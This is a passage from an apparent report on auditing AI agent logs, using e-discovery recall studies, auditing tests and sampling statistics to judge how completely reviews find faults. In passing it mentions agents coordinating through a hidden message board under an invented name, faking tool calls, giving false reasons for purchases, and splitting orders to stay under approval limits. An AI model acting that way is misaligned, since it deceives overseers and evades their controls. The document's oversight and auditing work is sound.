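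Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, average recall was 20%. It ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, so on nearly every request the lawyers had found much less than they believed. The true average was probably lower, because Blair and Maron did not count relevant documents outside the parts they sampled. They thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents the lawyers had missed.

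The lawyers were careful and consistent. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents twice, their judgments were almost identical. They were misled because about 79% of the documents the searches returned were relevant, which made the searches look good, and nothing on the screen showed which documents the searches had missed. Recall was also low when the lawyers ran the searches themselves. On five requests, they averaged 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

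The searches failed because the lawyers could not predict how other people would write. One request concerned an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" and some relevant names. In other documents, the accident was an "event", a "difficulty" or "the subject of your last letter". People who wanted to criticise tended to write "accident", while those who might have been to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". In another search, the researchers started with "trap correction" and found the same thing under the terms "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They gave up after 40 hours with no sign that they had found every term.

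Requiring more words made searches miss more relevant documents. A single common word could bring up more than 10,000 documents, so searchers required several words at once to get a manageable list. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of a given word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. If these chances are all independent, a search requiring five such words will find 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, of the relevant documents. In practice they are not independent, so the exact figure means little, but each added requirement can only remove documents from the results.

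*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) gives more background. San Francisco had brought a $237 million suit over cost overruns and delays in building BART, the region's rail system. The defendant persuaded the city that the defense had better control of the documents, which helped bring about a settlement shortly before the study. The defendant's confidence in the search system had therefore helped it in the dispute, whether or not that confidence was justified. IBM claimed that its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%.

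The study covers one lawsuit, two lawyers and old software, so its 20% figure shouldn't be applied elsewhere. Blair reports that Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on text search, thought such performance was typical of working systems and even rather good. If he was right, people who relied on other search systems had just as much reason to worry.

### Choosing transcripts without guessing the words

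The Hugging Face investigation had the same problem. OpenAI first selected transcripts by search terms, and that selection contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Agents invent names for things, as they did with "PHASEONE", and can describe a harmful act as harmless. Searching for words that describe a fault will work worst when the writer has a reason to play the fault down.

It is safer to search for something the activity requires, such as an account number, a server address or the name of a tool. A buying agent can describe a payment in any words, but it needs the supplier's bank details to make one. OpenAI's final search worked so well because agents could hardly use the message board without leaving its location in their transcripts.

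It is better to collect every transcript from the relevant agents, systems and dates than to choose transcripts by content. Copying files takes far less work than reading them, and the team can narrow the set later, when it can measure what each filter removes. Language models make broad collection more useful because they can recognise an accident described as a "difficulty", but only in transcripts the team has collected.

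Routine data cleaning can also remove evidence. Dubois and colleagues dropped empty and incomplete runs from their collection, which makes sense for comparing how well models perform. But in a review of what agents did to a company, a run that breaks off halfway might be the one in which something went badly wrong, so the team should keep such runs and mark them as incomplete.

### Two tests from financial auditing

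Auditors have long had to decide whether a company's books are complete and whether the entries in them are real. They use a separate test for each, and the two tests work in opposite directions.

To test whether the books are complete, an auditor starts with evidence from outside them, such as a supplier's delivery note, and looks for the matching entry. Auditors call this tracing. The clinics could do the same by picking payments from the bank statement and looking for the transcript in which an agent made each one. Starting from the transcripts wouldn't work, because a reviewer can't pick a transcript that is missing.

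Suppose the bank lists 4,000 payments from the account that the clinics' agents use. A reviewer picks 100 at random and finds 97 of them in the transcripts. The transcripts therefore cover an estimated 97% of the payments, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 99%. Between about 40 and 360 payments may have no transcript, a wide range for anyone who has to sign a statement that the record is complete.

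The three missing payments deserve more attention than the percentage. A member of staff may have made one by hand, so it would have no transcript. If all three came from the same agent on the same weekend, the reviewer should look at everything that agent did that weekend, because whatever removed those records may have removed others.

To test whether entries are genuine, the reviewer works in the opposite direction, picking payments from the transcripts and looking for them on the bank statement. Amount, date and recipient should all match. An entry with no counterpart might mean that the payment failed, the agent mistakenly reported paying, or somebody altered the record. This test could expose faked tool calls such as those METR found. A record can pass either test and fail the other. It might contain only genuine entries but omit half the payments, or include every payment along with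 some that never took place.

Both tests depend on an outside record that the agents could not write to. If the clinics compared the transcripts with a ledger that the buying agent also kept, an error or a lie could appear in both places. The tests also cover only actions that leave a trace elsewhere. A bank's records show payments, but not the suppliers an agent rejected, the messages it sent to another agent or its reasons. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could trace messages from the board to the transcripts only because they had a separate copy of the board.

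### What the logs must contain

These checks are possible only if the organisation recorded the right details when the agents were running. Storing everything would be too expensive for many firms, but a few items are cheap to store and very hard to reconstruct afterwards:

- *Identifiers.* Every run, agent and tool call needs its own number, along with the version of the model and the instructions in force at the time. The log of a payment should include the bank's reference, so that a reviewer can match the two without guessing.
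- *Times.* Each action needs a time from a shared clock, which the Hugging Face transcripts lacked.
- *Links between agents.* A message should carry the same number in the sender's transcript and the recipient's. When one agent starts another or gives it work, the log should say so. A reviewer could then follow the clinics' false reason from the buying agent to the budget agent.
- *Storage the agents cannot alter.* A separate system should write the log, using credentials that the agents don't have, and should permit additions but no changes or deletions. Numbering the entries in sequence makes a gap visible.

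Protected storage preserves whatever it receives, so if an agent can fake a tool's output before it reaches the logging system, the system will store the fake. For important actions, the tool should keep its own log as well. For example, the supplier database could record each query and the rows it returned, so reviewers could compare the transcript with an independent record.

### What European law requires

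The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but the clinics' buying agent probably would not, so these rules would not require the clinics to keep logs of it.

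Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the wording after this year's amendments. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

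Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately.

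None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

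Even when they apply, the three articles will not guarantee a record that anyone can review in the ways described above. They do not mention agents' written reasoning, links between agents or storage that agents cannot alter, and they do not specify how much of a log a person must read. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, the employer could already have lawfully deleted the log of the decision, unless it judged that the system's purpose called for keeping the log longer.

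## Sampling by hand: what a few hundred readings can show

Once the clinics have gathered their records, a purchasing manager can learn a good deal by reading a few hundred of them herself. She has to pick them at random, with every record equally likely to be picked. Records she picked by eye might be more interesting, but she couldn't use them to estimate how common a fault is in the rest.

### Why the size of the archive hardly matters

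Suppose the manager draws 400 purchases at random and finds a false reason in 20 of them, or 5%. A different 400 would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual formula for the likely error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the faulty share of the sample, n is the number of records read, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p at 0.05 and n at 400, the margin is about 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 2.9% and 7.1%. If many managers each drew a sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

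The formula does not include the size of the archive. If 5% of purchases are faulty, each random draw has a 5% chance of turning up a faulty one, whether the archive holds ten thousand purchases or ten million. The size matters only when the sample is a large part of the archive. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) uses a version of the formula that includes population size to calculate how many cattle to test for brucellosis, a bacterial disease. If about 15% have had it and the estimate should be within 3 percentage points, a population of 1,000,000 requires 545 tests. The same formula gives 517 for 10,000 cattle and 353 for 1,000.

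This helps organisations whose archives keep growing, as long as the fault is fairly common and they only want to know its rate. If they have no idea of the rate beforehand, they can assume 50%, which requires the largest sample. They would then need to read 385 records to estimate the rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

People often misapply that number to recall. Recall is a share of the relevant records only, so measuring it to within 5 points takes 385 *relevant* records, as Ahmadia and colleagues point out. A random sample needs about 7,700 records to include that many if one record in 20 is relevant, and 385,000 if one in 1,000 is. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how people sell and discuss legal search tools, says vendors and commentators grossly exaggerate how accurately samples can measure recall, and argues that describing a sample by its margin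 of error encourages the mistake.

### What a clean sample proves

The formula fails when the manager finds no faults. With p at zero, the margin is also zero, as if she had proved that the archive has no faults. She can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a sample with no faults would be surprising.

If the true rate is p, a random record is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random records are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Counting anything below 5% as surprising, the highest plausible rate is the one that satisfies:

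- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean readings, the manager can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For 99% confidence, she would replace the 3 with 4.6.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. If none of seven patients has it, the exact limit is 35% and the rule of three gives 43%, so the rule is too rough for very small samples. With a sample of 300, the two figures are almost identical. Carter and Woolson warn doctors not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no side effects.

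The same equation gives the number of readings needed to find a rare fault. If a fault affects 1 record in 10,000, the manager needs to read about 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten hours a transcript, that is 300,000 hours, or 167 working years. Even short records that take ten minutes each would take one person almost three years.

Splitting the sample weakens the guarantee for each part. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If the manager's 300 clean purchases came from six buying agents, 50 from each, the limit for each agent is 6%. The sample could still be clean if five agents were faultless and the sixth gave a false reason in one purchase out of twenty.

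The rule also assumes that the reader notices every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. If the manager would spot only 80% of the false reasons she read, the limit after 300 clean readings would be 1.25% instead of 1%. 80% may be optimistic, because noticing the clinics' original fault required finding a supplier that the agent had not mentioned.

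### Estimating how much a search missed

Reviewers also use random samples to check a search. They read some of the discard pile, use the faulty share as an estimate of elusion, and calculate:

recall = found ÷ (found + elusion × size of discard pile)

Suppose an archive of 1,000,000 records contains 1,000 faulty ones. A monitor picks out 5,000 records, and people confirm that 600 of them are faulty. The other 400 are among the 995,000 records the monitor didn't pick, so elusion (the share of unpicked records that are faulty) is about 0.04%. True recall is 600 ÷ (600 + 400), or 60%.

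The reviewers don't know about the 400 missed faults. They read 1,500 randomly chosen discarded records. The chance that all 1,500 are clean is about 0.9996 to the power of 1,500, or 55%. If that happens, they estimate elusion at zero and recall at 600 ÷ 600, or 100%. So a search that missed 400 of 1,000 faults is more likely than not to appear to have found them all.

Each faulty record in the sample represents about 663 in the pile, so finding one lowers the estimate to 48%, and finding two lowers it to 31%. A sample of this size cannot produce an estimate close to the true 60%.

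Even though the sample was clean, the rule of three means that elusion could be as high as 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%. That would mean 1,990 missed faults and a recall of 600 ÷ 2,590, or 23%. The reviewers can therefore claim only that recall is probably at least 23%. Other evidence, such as an earlier random sample of the whole archive, might narrow the range, but that sample would also have to be very large because only one record in 1,000 is faulty.

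Lawyers customarily sample 2,399 documents for this check, roughly enough to measure elusion to within 2 percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the profession's attachment to the number an "odd fixation". In this example, 2% of the discard pile would be almost 20,000 records, far more than all the faulty records in the archive. The real error would be smaller because the fault is so rare, but a sample of 2,399 would still have a 38% chance of containing no faulty records.

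Bad incentives make this worse. Webber (2012) observes in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who evaluate their own search and report a single figure for recall can make their results look better by reading less, because a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a missed document. If the reviewers read 150 discarded records instead of 1,500, their chance of reporting 100% recall would rise from 55% to 94%.

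Reporting a range as well as the estimate removes most of that incentive, but the method of calculating the range matters. In Webber's simulations of large legal searches, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. The method he recommends weights every possible number of faulty records in each pile by how well it fits the samples, then draws thousands of combinations and calculates the recall for each. For the clean sample of 1,500, this gives a range of about 26% to almost 100%, so a director would at least know not to rely on the estimate.

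A useful estimate would take far more reading. The reviewers would need to read about 130,000 discarded records to estimate the number of missed faults (400) to within 100 either way, which would put recall between 55% and 67%. At ten minutes per record, this would take 12 working years.

### Passing the test on the third attempt

Reviewers who find a fault in the discard pile often search a while longer and then draw a new sample, repeating this until a sample is clean. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that repeating a test until it succeeds biases the result, because the review tends to stop on a lucky sample. In the example above, a single sample of 1,500 has a 55% chance of being clean. If the extra searching finds almost nothing, three such samples have a 91% chance of including at least one clean one. Anyone who reports a clean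 sample should also report how many samples came before it.

Reviewers can avoid the problem by setting up the test before the search starts. They read random records from the whole archive until they have a set of faulty ones, keep that set from whoever runs the search, and later count how many of those records the search found. Lewis and colleagues calculate that finding all 14 of 14 supports a claim of at least 80% recall with 95% confidence, because a search with 80% recall would do so only 4% of the time. A search with 60% recall would find all 14 less than once in a thousand attempts. With a set of 50, the search could miss five and the result would still support the same claim.

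Such a small set works because it contains only faulty records, but if one record in 1,000 is faulty, reviewers have to read about 14,000 to find 14. Planting made-up faults would take much less work, though they might be easier to find than real ones.

Whichever test they use, the readers should not know what the search decided about each record. Someone who knows that the search rejected every record in a pile expects to find nothing in it. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend mixing the records and having qualified people judge them blind. Those people should then recheck every record on which they disagree with the search, and log each judgment they change.

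### Reading more where more is at stake

In a simple random sample, a 200-euro order of gloves is as likely to come up as a 200,000-euro scanner. If the clinics' agents made 50,000 purchases and only 1,000 were above 50,000 euros, a random sample of 600 would include about 12 of the expensive ones, too few to say anything useful about the purchases the director worries about most.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the archive into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The manager could read 300 expensive purchases and 300 cheap ones. Suppose she finds false reasons in 30 of the expensive ones (10%) and 6 of the cheap ones (2%). To estimate the total, she multiplies each group's faulty share by the group's size and adds the results:

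- expensive: 1,000 × 10% = 100
- cheap: 49,000 × 2% = 980
- total: 1,080 of 50,000, or about 2.2%

If she skipped the weighting and divided 36 by 600, she would get 6%, almost three times too high.

Her design gives a good estimate for expensive purchases, 10% with a margin of about 3 points. But it widens the margin on the overall estimate to about 1.6 points, from the 1.2 that a simple random sample of 600 would have given. She spent half her readings on 2% of the archive, so each cheap purchase she read stands for 163 others, and misjudging one would change the estimated total by that many. This trade-off is reasonable if the expensive purchases matter most.

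Stevenson explains that stratifying can also improve the overall estimate when records within each group are similar and the groups differ. Webber adds that the gain is larger if reviewers read more from groups where faulty and clean records are both common, because a group that is almost all clean or almost all faulty needs fewer readings. The manager could group purchases by signs of trouble, such as an unusually fast run. She must still draw records at random from every group, including the ones that look safe.

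Strata are especially useful when a record can get lost in more than one place. ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, published an invented example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Software ranks 5,000,000 documents, and people read the top 1,000,000 and mark each as relevant or not. Checkers then sample each of the three resulting groups, which are the documents marked relevant, those marked not relevant, and the 4,000,000 left unread.

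| Pile | Documents | Checkers read | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Checkers who sampled only the unread pile would take all 250,000 marked documents as correct and calculate recall as 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles gives 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%, because people had read and wrongly rejected most of the missing documents. These numbers are extreme, but ACEDS cites a real document review in a federal regulatory matter that reported 100% recall from its discard pile when a wider sample showed 64%. The sample sizes in the example come from a 2018 court order in an American antitrust case about chicken, and courts have since required the same kind of sample in litigation over insulin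 prices and Uber.

Organisations that use monitors face the same risk. At Anthropic, for example, further automated review decides which flagged transcripts reach a person. A sample of only the transcripts that the monitor never flagged would miss serious cases that it flagged but a later step dismissed. The dismissed flags need a separate sample, probably a large one, since something about each looked wrong.

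### Records that resemble one another

Reading many records from a few teams of agents is often easier than reading a few records from many teams, because the reader has to learn each team's task, tools and standing instructions only once. But agents in the same team tend to make the same mistakes, so the tenth record from a team adds less information than the first.

Stevenson gives the standard correction for this, which statisticians call the design effect:

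design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of records read from each team, and ρ (rho) measures how alike records from the same team are, from 0 (no more alike than records from different teams) to 1 (identical). Suppose a company has hundreds of agent teams, and a reviewer picks 20 at random and reads 50 records from each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The 1,000 records then give only about as much information as 170 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 5.9). For a fault found in 5% of the records, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, whereas ignoring the teams would give 1.4.

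A value of 0.1 is plausible but not certain. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most measured values lie between 0 and 0.2, with a very wide range, but it covers groups of people, such as students in seminars. Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions might be more alike than students. If a vendor's rule required every agent in a team to prefer certain suppliers, ρ for that fault could be close to 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that in such cases the effective sample size approaches the number of groups. The reviewer would then learn about as much from 1,000 records as from 20.

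Reading more records from the same teams hardly helps. With ρ at 0.1, 500 records from each of the 20 teams would be equivalent to about 196 independent records, for ten times the work. Five records from each of 200 teams would be equivalent to about 714, with no more reading than in the original plan, although the reviewer would have to learn 200 sets of instructions.

The same correction applies when a sample contains no faults. If the original 1,000 records had none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the fault rate at 0.3%, but with 170 effective records the limit is about 1.8%. The correction isn't necessary if the reviewer draws individual records at random from the whole archive, or if the 20 teams are the only ones the company has, because the teams are then strata.

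### Single events and patterns across records

Suppose one of the clinics' 50,000 purchases was a fraud that cost 900,000 euros. A random sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including it. It would be well worth the manager's time to put every payment above 500,000 euros into a stratum and read all of them. That works because she can see the size of each payment in advance. If the decisive event were a short message in which one agent told another to skip a check, she could not know which stratum to read in full.

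Some faults don't appear in any single record. The clinics' buying agent needs approval for anything above 50,000 euros, so it could split a 90,000-euro order into two orders of 45,000. Each transcript would look like a routine purchase. If the manager reads a random 1% of purchases, she has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing both halves. If the order were split into three, her chance of drawing all three parts would be about 1 in a million. She would also have to notice that they belonged together.

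A reviewer would be more likely to notice that an agent had split an order into two purchases if she drew suppliers at random, instead of purchases, and read everything the agents bought from each one. She would then see both purchases together, unless the agent had used two suppliers. To find any pattern that spans several records this way, someone has to guess beforehand what connects them.

The directing agent in the Hugging Face attack shows both the limits and the usefulness of sampling. A reader who opened a few transcripts at random might have seen agents receiving work from "PHASEONE" without realising how much of the work came from one agent. Once the investigators knew that, they could roughly measure its influence from a random sample of 30 agents. Nine of the 30 had received work that traced back to it, which suggests that the share among all the agents was between about 15% and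 50%.

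## Technology-assisted review in litigation and what it teaches

A random sample can tell the clinics' director roughly how many purchases went through on a false reason, but it won't find most of them. Lawyers need more than an estimate, because a party to an American lawsuit has to hand over the relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by RAND, a research institute, which put reading at about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. To cut that cost, law firms turned to technology-assisted review, in which software ranks or classifies documents based on human judgments or instructions.

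### Training a model once

The first commercial systems learned from a fixed batch of examples. People marked each document in a training set as relevant or not, and the software used the language that the relevant documents shared to predict how people would mark the rest. People also marked a separate control set, which the software didn't learn from. They compared its predictions for those documents with their own marks to see how well it handled text it hadn't seen.

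If the predictions are poor, people mark more training documents and the software builds a new model. They stop when the model does well enough on the control set and further examples hardly improve it. The finished model then scores the whole collection, and people read only the documents with high scores.

### Learning while people read

In continuous active learning, the software learns from reviewers' decisions as they make them, so there is no separate training stage. It keeps rescoring the unread documents, typically from 1 to 100, and usually puts the highest-scoring ones next in the queue. A team can instead choose to read the documents whose scores are least certain. That may train the model faster, but the team will probably reach the most important documents later.

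Reviewers stop when relevant documents become rare in the queue. If 60 of the first 100 documents were relevant but only 2 of the latest 100 are, finding another one takes a lot of reading. The team then checks a random sample of the unread documents. ACEDS describes this as probably the most widely used method for large reviews. One advantage is that a person has read everything the team hands over, apart from items such as attachments to a relevant document.

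When the review queue stops turning up relevant documents, it can mean that few remain, or that the model has run out of the kind it was trained to recognize. Suppose the clinics used this method and the first false reasons they found all concerned delivery dates. The software would learn to rank records that mention deliveries near the top, and might rank false claims about prices near the bottom. The purchasing manager could not tell from the queue alone whether few false reasons remained or the software was missing them.

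### Giving a language model written instructions

In the newest procedure, a lawyer writes instructions in ordinary language describing what makes a document relevant, and a large language model applies them to each document. People mark a control set without seeing the model's answers, compare their answers with the model's, and rewrite the instructions where the model went wrong. They repeat this until the answers agree well enough, then run the model with the final instructions on the whole collection.

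Jeremy Pickens, a search expert at the legal services company Elevate, sees this as essentially a return to the train-once procedure, with instructions in place of the trained model (Elevate, 2026). He warns that the old rule against training on test data still applies. A lawyer who rewrites the instructions ten times to fix mistakes on the same 200 documents may end up with instructions that suit those 200 and do worse on the rest. Measuring the final version therefore requires a fresh sample.

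Written instructions are useful for rare faults because the model doesn't need dozens of examples to start. The clinics could describe a false reason without having found one. Agreement on a control set is a reason to stop adjusting the instructions, and a queue that no longer turns up relevant documents is a reason to stop reading, but somebody still has to sample the whole collection to learn how many relevant documents the review missed.

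### How reading everything lost its special status

Many lawyers used to treat reading every document as the standard that other methods had to match. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, trace this to beliefs that legal relevance is unusually well defined and that lawyers are unusually good at judging it. They found little scientific evidence on whether reading every document works better than other methods.

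*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) reports one of the few direct tests. When Verizon acquired MCI, another telecommunications company, the US Justice Department demanded documents to judge the effect on competition. Verizon had 225 lawyers review 1.6 million items. The review took about four months, at 16 hours a day and seven days a week, and cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document. Verizon handed over 176,440 items.

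About two years later, two new teams of five experienced reviewers judged the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing what the first lawyers had decided. Two companies also ran their software on the collection. The table shows how well the teams and the software reproduced the original lawyers' decisions, counting those decisions as correct.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
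| Human team A | 49% | 20% |
| Human team B | 54% | 18% |
| Software C | 46% | 27% |
| Software D | 53% | 29% |

The software reproduced the original decisions about as well as the new teams did, but neither did it well. Each team found only about half of the documents that the original lawyers had marked relevant. The new teams also disagreed with each other. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both marked only 28%.

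Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software was no less accurate than a team of reviewers. Their hypothesis concerned simple agreement with the original decisions, which the software matched about 83% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% for the human teams. Agreement is a poor measure here because the original lawyers had marked fewer than 10% of documents relevant, so a program that rejected everything would have scored over 90%. Recall and precision are a fairer test, and the software's advantage on them is much smaller.

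The scores depended more on whose decisions were treated as correct than on whether people or software did the review. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer and one of the study's authors, decided the 1,487 documents on which the new teams disagreed. When Grossman and Cormack treated his decisions and the teams' shared answers as correct, the teams' recall rose to 77% and 84%. They couldn't score the software this way because one of the companies had used those decisions in its own work, so they considered the comparison between people and software inconclusive.

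Grossman and Cormack's own evidence came from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research programme in which teams tested search methods on a shared collection of 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. The teams searched for documents that answered invented legal requests, including one about financial forecasts and another about fantasy football. They studied the results of two teams, one from the legal search firm H5 and one from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack used a form of active learning first developed to filter spam.

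They compared these teams' results with what the conference's official assessors, law students and professional reviewers, would have achieved by reading everything. Both teams did better overall. JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* says the machine-assisted reviews had similar recall but far higher precision. It adds that the human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, and that only 4% of the misses were debatable.

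No assessor read the whole collection, so the human results in the comparison are estimates from samples. The answer key also came partly from the contestants, who could appeal to a senior lawyer when they thought an assessor had made a mistake. A year earlier, under the same rules, about 80% of 966 appeals succeeded, raising the leading team's recall by 47%, to 62%. The success rate suggests that the assessors made many errors, but contestants had the most reason to look for errors that hurt their own scores.

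The two studies gave good reason to abandon full reading as the standard, mainly because they showed how much careful readers disagreed, but weaker reason to trust any particular software.

### What the courts accepted

Judges soon allowed the new methods. In *Da Silva Moore* (2012), the court called computer-assisted review "an acceptable way to search for relevant [electronically stored information] in appropriate cases". Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a court said it was settled law that a party may use technology-assisted review if it wants to. Later that year, the court set out a procedure for checking whether each side's documents were adequate.

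Ahmadia and colleagues observe that lawyers had rarely questioned manual reading, because everyone understood how it worked. Once software took over part of the job, nobody could watch how that part was done, so lawyers demanded proof of completeness and began to measure what they had previously taken on trust.

These rulings also changed what it meant to vouch for a review. Under the federal rules, a lawyer must certify that a response to a document request is proper, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who uses software can't honestly claim to know what is in the unread documents, so the certification has to depend on the process and on the tests of its results.

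It is less clear how far this acceptance extends to language models. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), a survey by the law firm Winston & Strawn of the legal position early this year, found no legal authority declaring generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents are relevant. In *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, McQuillen and McCann (2026) recommend active learning where a court or regulator must approve the method, because there are precedents for using it.

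### Two tests of a language model

Both of the following tests used aiR for Review, a language-model tool from Relativity, which sells software for legal document review. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran it on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter and compared its decisions with those of human reviewers. The advance version of the article reports 89% recall and 85% precision, but the published version reports 83.9% recall. The tool performed less consistently when sorting documents by legal issue. The study assumed the human decisions were correct, so the recall and precision figures measure how well the tool agreed with the reviewers.

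The second test had a better design. Redgrave LLP, a law firm, published it as a working paper in June 2026. The test used 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids or sales wasn't enough.

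In one review, a lawyer wrote instructions for the AI tool. In the other, a 24-person team supplied by Cimplifi used Relativity's active-learning software over seven working days. The team didn't know it was taking part in a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). An expert who hadn't seen the AI's decisions then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection and found 73 relevant.

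| | AI workflow | Active learning with 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The recall figures depend on only 73 documents. If 88% means the AI found 64 of them, its 95% interval runs from about 78% to 93%. If the team found 47, its interval runs from about 53% to 74%. So the AI very probably did better on this collection, though the size of its lead is uncertain. The sample suggests about 3,300 relevant documents in all, of which the AI missed roughly 400 and the team roughly 1,200.

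The difference in hours is a little misleading, because people had read everything the other team selected, whereas nobody could have properly read the nearly 10,000 documents the AI selected in 18 hours. A careful litigant might want people to check the AI's selection before handing it over. The volunteers who judged documents for TREC in 2008 managed about 21.5 an hour, and at that speed the check would take some 450 hours. Even with the check, the AI workflow would need less than half the team's time. In *Results Are In*, Keeling accepts that the AI's lower precision means more reading, and argues that this is often worthwhile when missing a document would have serious consequences.

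The low precision here doesn't mean the tool was much worse than in the first test. In the expert's sample, it wrongly selected 151 of the 927 irrelevant documents, or about 16%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 84% in a collection where half the documents were relevant. Readers can meaningfully compare precision between two reviews only if they know how common relevant documents were in each.

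### How a check could report 100%

The active-learning team had tested its own work before the expert's results were known, using the usual method of sampling the discard pile. The sample contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. As mentioned earlier, a wider sample put this review's recall at 64%.

The check missed relevant documents that people had read and wrongly rejected, as in ACEDS's invented example. Relativity's *Project Validation statistics* defines its elusion rate by the relevant documents in the uncoded, low-ranking part of the sample, which excludes documents people have already marked.

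The mistake can also spread, because the software treats the reviewer's decision as correct and may learn to rank similar documents lower. Some of those documents could then stay unread and end up in the discard pile. A sample of that pile might include them, but a person who reads the sample and misunderstands the rule in the same way won't catch the error.

In a passage quoted by ACEDS, the Redgrave paper argues that the two figures don't conflict, because the 100% describes what the software discarded and the 64% describes how much of the relevant material the whole process found. It attributes the 64% to the combined work of the reviewers, the vendor's quality control and the team's calibration, and doesn't treat it as a measure of the software alone. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, agrees but thinks this makes the result more damaging.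 A lawyer has to vouch for the whole process, and this review passed a standard check, correctly used, despite missing more than a third of the relevant material.

The problem extends beyond this team. ACEDS cites a 2024 study by Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues that compared the two kinds of check on 169,000 documents. In all five cases ACEDS lists, the discard-pile check gave higher recall figures than sampling all the piles: 94% versus 65%, 89% versus 69%, 40% versus 24%, 67% versus 42%, and 91% versus 55%.

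An organisation could easily build the same flaw into its review of agents. If staff wrongly dismiss some of a monitor's flags, and engineers then adjust the monitor to produce fewer flags like those, the monitor will repeat the staff's mistake on later records. The same staff might not notice the mistake even if they check the unflagged records.

### The expert who changed his answers

The expert had marked as irrelevant 151 documents that the AI classified as relevant. After his blind review, the researchers showed him these documents again, with the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, moved six more to "borderline".

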